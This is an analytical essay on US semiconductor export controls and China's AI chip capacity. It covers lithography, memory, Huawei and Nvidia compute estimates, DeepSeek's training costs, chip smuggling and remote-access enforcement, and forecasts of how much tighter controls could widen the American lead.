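- ASML's chief executive suggested in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that it would have pre-commercial EUV tools by 2030. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* cites both and finds them too vague.
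- American Affairs thinks a working machine could come before 2030, but its most optimistic case rests on unverified accounts from industry observers.

Some of these forecasts are compatible, since a machine that prints a few chips in 2030 could still be years from printing them cheaply. Jo's experts also suggest reasons to discount the announcements. Research teams that depend on state money need to show results, and Beijing may hope to persuade Washington that US restrictions are pointless.

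China is closer to making its own DUV machines. Tom's Hardware reports that it plans to make about five immersion machines, the more advanced DUV type, in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. ASML supplies about 130 a year. An earlier version of the Chinese design drew comparisons with a model ASML introduced in 2008, and many critical parts still come from Japan. Goodrich wrote in 2024 that China still relied on the imported machines it already had, and it still does for every advanced chip it makes.

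### Memory

Goodrich credited China with building an impressive memory industry from nothing. He said its companies hoped to exploit a gap in the 2022 controls, which did not restrict stacking DRAM, which is how HBM is made. The December 2024 rules left the companies little time to do so.

Chinese chipmakers have made progress anyway, and their ordinary DRAM is already good enough for an expensive phone. Ahmad and Wagner found memory from the Chinese company CXMT in some versions of Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max and Samsung memory in others. They judge CXMT's process to be about one generation behind the one Samsung used for a related model, a process that has been in volume production since 2022.

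HBM is harder because a fault in one layer can spoil the whole stack. American Affairs considers CXMT the only mainland company with a well-documented path to producing meaningful volumes of HBM in 2026. It expects CXMT to make mostly older generations (HBM2 and HBM2E), with a limited start on HBM3. Nvidia's H200, an older-generation AI chip, already uses the more advanced HBM3E. YMTC plans to enter DRAM but is unlikely to ship much HBM in 2026.

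The shortage of high-bandwidth memory has limited China's production of AI chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that in 2025 Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million AI processor dies, the bare chips before packaging. It expected only 200,000 to 300,000 finished AI chips because of the memory shortage.

### Huawei's AI chips against Nvidia's

In *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the two companies by total computing power, multiplying the performance of each chip by the number made. He took the performance figures mostly from the companies' own product plans and had to estimate production.

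| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the median case, Huawei's share starts below 3 percent and falls to 1 percent by 2027, even though its production at least doubles each year, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. McGuire expects Nvidia's best chip to go from five times as powerful as Huawei's best to 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Huawei's plans for 2026 included chips with less processing performance than its best 2025 chip.

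McGuire uses these estimates to argue for keeping the export controls, but his assumptions are generous to Huawei. Even his median case uses the high end of public estimates for 2025, when the US Commerce Department expected Huawei to make only 200,000 chips. But his figures leave out other Chinese designers such as Cambricon, and Nvidia sells to the whole world, so the ratio does not measure the gap in compute between China and the United States.

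*The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy*, a RealClearMarkets commentary, cites much higher forecasts of more than 800,000 Huawei AI chips in 2025 and five million in 2026. Its author heads Hydra Host, a company that manages AI data centres. He wants the United States to sell more AI hardware abroad, which might benefit his company, and he does not show how the forecasts were made. Even if they are right, five million chips would give Huawei only a little over a tenth of Nvidia's computing power on McGuire's assumptions.

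American Affairs gives a third figure, three million AI chips a year from all Chinese designers, which it calls an upper bound. It multiplies 100,000 wafers by 30 good chips per wafer. But it expects China to have capacity for roughly 100,000 wafers per month by the end of 2026, so a full year's output could in theory be far higher. Phone chips would take some of those wafers. The rest of the difference suggests that usable capacity or yields are lower than these inputs imply, or that a memory shortage limits production first.

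Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that limited capacity had kept supplies of the company's Ascend 950 AI chips below domestic demand, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026). Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, said phone chips and AI chips were competing for the same scarce production capacity. Goodrich expected such a shortage in 2024, when he wrote that China would struggle to make enough advanced chips for AI even if it managed to get more out of its chipmaking tools.

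### The instruction set

In 2026, Goodrich and David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, published *China Presses a Weakness in America's Tech Policy* in the Wall Street Journal. They argue that Washington has spent a decade securing fabs, lithography, packaging and critical minerals while barely considering the instruction set architecture, the language in which software tells a processor to calculate, move data or carry out other commands.

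Two instruction sets, x86 and Arm, have dominated mainstream computing for more than two decades. Intel and AMD are almost the only companies that design x86 chips, which run most personal computers and servers. Arm chips run most smartphones and are spreading into cars, defence systems and AI. Arm's owner has historically licensed the instruction set to many chip designers. Feith and Goodrich call the instruction set a new choke point and want US chip strategy to address who controls it.

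An instruction set is a different kind of choke point from an EUV machine, because it is a specification that engineers can replace without building anything physical. RISC-V, an open alternative to x86 and Arm, is free to use. The main obstacle to switching is software, since programs built for those two must be rebuilt or translated to run on RISC-V. If Chinese companies switched, they would depend less on Western licences for phones, cars and servers, but they would still need SMIC's scarce wafers and CXMT's memory to make the chips.

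## What export controls can and cannot do

Huawei's shortage of production capacity suggests that the controls on chipmaking tools have held China back. It doesn't follow that they have slowed Chinese AI by much, because Chinese companies can also stockpile, smuggle or rent American chips. Goodrich thinks the controls are useful but can only delay China. He made this case in three interviews between December 2024 and March 2025, not as a formal argument. The reconstruction below draws on all three, and the order and wording are not his:

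1. Better AI will keep needing more compute, both to train models and to run them for users.
2. Controls reduce the compute China can get, but only after a lag, because they don't affect the chips it already has.
3. They work only as well as governments enforce them.
4. They hold China back but also push it to develop its own technology faster, so their effect is temporary.
5. The time they buy helps only if the United States uses it to strengthen its own research and industry.

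The lag makes the argument hard to disprove, since supporters can always say the effect is still to come. But Goodrich gave a rough timescale when he told the Hoover Institution in December 2024 that it was too early to judge, because the first big package was only two years old and a new chip takes two or three years to design. That package is now four years old, so it is fair to ask for results. The lag also gives China time to replace American chips. If it does so before its existing stock becomes obsolete, the controls will have gained the United States very little time.

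### DeepSeek as a test

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, on 20 January 2025. It performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model and seemed to have cost far less. Nvidia's share price fell sharply, and to many people the export controls seemed to have failed.

Goodrich (2025), in *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment*, called the panic over DeepSeek "mostly a misunderstanding". He said the company had bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021 and had long been experimenting on its own supercomputer. He also said that DeepSeek claimed to have spent $5.5 million, but that some outside estimates that included engineering and other accumulated costs were closer to $100 million. In March he told US-China Today that DeepSeek had used "just under 2,000" H800 chips, while companies like OpenAI used tens of thousands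 or even more than 100,000.

DeepSeek's own papers broadly support these figures, but the chip count and the dollar figure belong to a different model. DeepSeek first trained a general model, V3, and then turned it into R1 with further training that rewarded correct answers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) give the computing for each stage:

| | V3 | Further training for R1 |
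| --- | --- | --- |
| H800 chips | 2,048 | 512 |
| Chip-hours | 2.788 million | 147,000 |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $5.576 million | $294,000 |

The $5.5 million is therefore the cost of V3, and R1 brings the total to about $5.9 million. Both figures estimate what renting the chips for the training itself would cost. They leave out salaries, and the V3 report says its figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The table also omits the A100s DeepSeek used to try out R1's methods on a smaller model. Comparing $5.5 million with what an American company spends on data centres is misleading. The $100 million estimate is probably a better guide to the full cost, but Goodrich didn't say who made it or how.

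DeepSeek's engineers confirm in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) that the company's computing cluster had 10,000 A100s. They report that their design achieved 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's own A100 system at roughly half the construction cost.

### The A800 and H800

DeepSeek could buy H800s legally because of a gap in the US export rules of October 2022. In August 2022 the US government had told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the A100 and the newer H100 to China. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get H100s, according to The Wire China (2025). The October rules restricted chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed down the connections, left the processing speed almost unchanged, and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. BIS closed the gap a year later.

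Slower connections between chips slow training because thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results. DeepSeek reduced the delay by having the chips do most of this communication while they were also calculating. The restriction may have encouraged that work, although every company that trains on thousands of chips has some version of this problem.

Goodrich argued that if the Biden administration had closed the gap sooner, DeepSeek might have had to use its A100s, and R1 would have taken longer and been harder to train. A rough calculation suggests that he was right but that the delay might have been modest. If one H800 does the work of three to six A100s (roughly the ratio of their peak speeds, depending on the number format), V3 would have needed 8.4 to 16.7 million A100-hours, or 35 to 70 days on all 10,000 of DeepSeek's A100s. DeepSeek actually took about two months.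 The calculation ignores the A100's smaller memory and the time lost to communication. It also assumes that DeepSeek would have stopped all other work on the cluster, although it needed those chips for the experiments that made V3 and R1 possible. The H800s probably had more effect on how many experiments DeepSeek could run than on whether it could train the final model.

### Efficiency

R1 is also the basis for a more general objection, that limiting the number of chips may not achieve much if a company can train a leading model on 2,000 of them. Goodrich replied that OpenAI, Google and others could use the same efficient methods, which DeepSeek had published, on far more chips, and that this would in theory increase their advantage.

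Goodrich also pointed out that a company needs chips to serve its users, even if it trained its model cheaply. DeepSeek stopped accepting new accounts after R1's release and blamed cyberattacks. Goodrich guessed that it had more likely run out of computing power.

His reply works if the aim is to keep the United States ahead, but it is weaker if the aim is to deny China a particular capability. If a model needs a certain level of skill to help design a weapon or plan a cyberattack, more efficient training lets China reach that level with fewer chips, even if American companies have better models by then. The security aims of the 2022 controls were largely to deny China such capabilities, and a relative lead does not achieve that.

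### Smuggling, renting and enforcement

"Your rules are only as good as the ones you enforce," Goodrich said in the Hoover interview. Chinese companies had stockpiled chips, smuggled others in, and obtained chips made by TSMC. When the host asked what the Biden administration should have done differently on China, he said it should have implemented the export controls better. He acknowledged this was hard, because the supply chains cross many countries and the rules take teams of lawyers to understand.

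Later events support Goodrich. In May 2026, Quartz (2026) reported on whether Chinese AI companies had obtained advanced Nvidia chips, including the Blackwell generation, through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. BIS responded with guidance that sales to such subsidiaries had needed a licence since 2023. Chinese companies could also rent American chips in foreign data centres without importing them.

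Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and Nvidia customer, became the most prominent case. It is under investigation for allegedly routing large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illicit transfers, and it has since hired lawyers to count its chips.

The case became a political scandal in the autumn of 2026. The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies believed Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was passing information to Beijing, and that she had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. He resigned on 12 November, according to MPR News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026).

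The spying allegation remains unproven. ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department had not concluded that Huang was a spy, and that Beijing called the allegations unsubstantiated. Singapore questioned her in 2025 and found insufficient evidence of a crime.

The Commerce Department's conduct matters more for Goodrich's argument. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note, cites reports that the department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. For months, the department also delayed adding Megaspeed to the Entity List, despite pressure from the Treasury secretary and others. If those reports are right, the rules failed because an agency chose not to use them, and longer regulations would not have helped.

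On 15 November the government released a new rule on remote access. BIS (2026) issued it but credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. It is an interim final rule, which means that it took effect (on 19 November) before the end of public comment, which runs until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the main changes:

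- Exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, or with a Chinese ultimate parent.
- Advanced chips need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.
- Foundries have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip, which addresses the kind of access to TSMC that Goodrich had complained about.
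- Data centres that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of computing power, or roughly 700 to 850 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The H800 has about the same processing performance, so the 2,048 H800s used to train V3 would be well above the limit, but the 512 used to turn it into R1 would be below it. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips for that kind of further training.

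The rule also depends on what the exporter knows about a data centre's customers and their owners, and BIS must be able to check this abroad. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List. A week later, Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that President Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett had promised tighter controls if the government confirmed that the most advanced chips had reached China.

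Supporters of tighter controls want Congress to step in. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Scissors and Wong (2026) argue that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes China can exploit.

### Selling China weaker chips

The Trump administration was also allowing more legal sales while officials argued over smuggling. The H20 was Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market after BIS banned the H800. Its processing power was low, but Goodrich said in February 2025 that a number of experts still considered it very good for inference. According to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, the administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July.

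In December 2025 Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20. The rule that followed on 14 January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Wilson Sonsini's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* (2026) lists the conditions. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States. The exporter must show that the sales won't delay American orders, and the total computing power it sells to China can't exceed half of what it ships to American customers. The chips also incur a 25 percent tariff when they enter the United States for testing, so the government gets a share of each sale.

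A Commerce Department official told Congress in February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Nvidia later received licences for limited quantities but reportedly expected no meaningful shipments in the near term. CSIS, in *Export Controls: National Security Tool or Industrial Policy Lever?*, attributes this to restrictions by both the US and Chinese governments.

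One of the main arguments against the controls, made by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, is that tightening them speeds up China's progress towards self-reliance, while selling chips would keep China dependent on American technology. Nvidia would profit from those sales, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives. If Chinese developers build everything on Nvidia chips, Huawei has fewer customers and less money to improve its own chips.

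Beijing's restrictions on purchases weaken Huang's case, since he can't keep China dependent if its government won't allow it. Goodrich's reply to the self-reliance argument also weakens Huang's case. He said China was already investing in chipmaking equipment, materials, software, AI chips and memory before the controls. He said the investment had increased since, but he found it hard to tell whether the controls or the wider breakdown in relations had caused this. His reply is fair about Beijing's intentions but less convincing about Chinese companies, which often preferred foreign chips and had little reason to buy inferior domestic ones until Washington restricted the alternatives.

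CSIS opposes expanding the controls further and criticizes the government for also using them to raise revenue, support industrial policy and gain leverage in trade talks. The 25 percent tariff on the H200 is an example. If the chips threaten national security, the tariff doesn't make them safer, and it makes it harder to persuade allies that the controls are about security. However, the Congressional Research Service reports the concern that looser controls would fill gaps in China's supply of advanced chips and give up part of the American advantage.

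Goodrich gave his three interviews before all of these sales decisions, so any account of his views on the H200 rule or the events of November 2026 would be a guess.

### How much difference tighter controls could make

Rhodium Group compared how two policies would affect the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese firms. Under the first, the US government makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent computing power from large American cloud providers. Under the second, it enforces the controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

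| US computing power as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deals and managed access | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

These estimates support Goodrich's view in early 2025 that America's remaining advantage was in hardware and infrastructure. They also show why critics and supporters can both have a point. If China's chip production grows slowly regardless of US policy, strict enforcement more than triples the American advantage in 2030. But if strict enforcement causes China's production to grow quickly, the advantage in 2030 is fivefold under either policy, and strict enforcement only widens the American lead in the years before.

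The evidence on Chinese manufacturing favours supporters of the controls for now, and McGuire's case for keeping them rests on it. Huawei already has every reason to make more AI chips, so more motivation won't quickly raise its output. The critics' argument gets stronger over time, as Chinese toolmakers improve.

Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is somewhere between the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influence in the White House will keep the United States from committing to either. China would continue to pursue self-reliance in the meantime.

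### The lead in models and the use of time

Goodrich said in February 2025 that Americans had thought they were two years ahead of China in AI, but that the lead now looked more like three to six months, and that the two countries might be level, particularly in algorithms. The test results of DeepSeek's R1 model are consistent with a short lead. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, compared with 79.2 percent for the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1. R1 was somewhat behind o1 on difficult science questions (71.5 to 75.7 percent) and well behind on short factual ones (30.1 to 47.0 percent). OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, about four months before R1.

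Release dates can understate a lead, because companies often have stronger models that they haven't released. The estimate also covers only early 2025, and Rhodium's figures for 2026 and beyond can't update it, because they measure computing power rather than the lead. A country with a sixth of the compute isn't necessarily six times as far behind, since it can copy published methods, and reproducing a result usually takes less computing power than discovering it. The shortage may instead limit how many users Chinese companies can serve and how many experiments they can run.

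The value of a lead of a few months depends partly on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Rhodium describes a dispute over what happens if models can eventually build their successors without human help. The AI company Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the United States has a limited window in which to use its compute advantage. They also argue that it can risk slowing its own development for safety only if China slows too. Huang and others see self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI. If Anthropic is right, Goodrich's fifth premise is too strict, because even a short delay could be decisive without any new spending on research.

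If progress is more gradual, Goodrich's condition matters a great deal. He told US-China Today that the controls "only buy the United States and its allies some time". He said China was increasing its spending on science and technology by over 10 percent while US federal spending was flat or falling. American companies were still investing heavily, but he considered public research a separate strength, citing EUV lithography, which began with research by the US Department of Energy. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, similarly concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, so the government should combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation. By Goodrich's account in March 2025, the United States was restricting exports but not investing enough in innovation.
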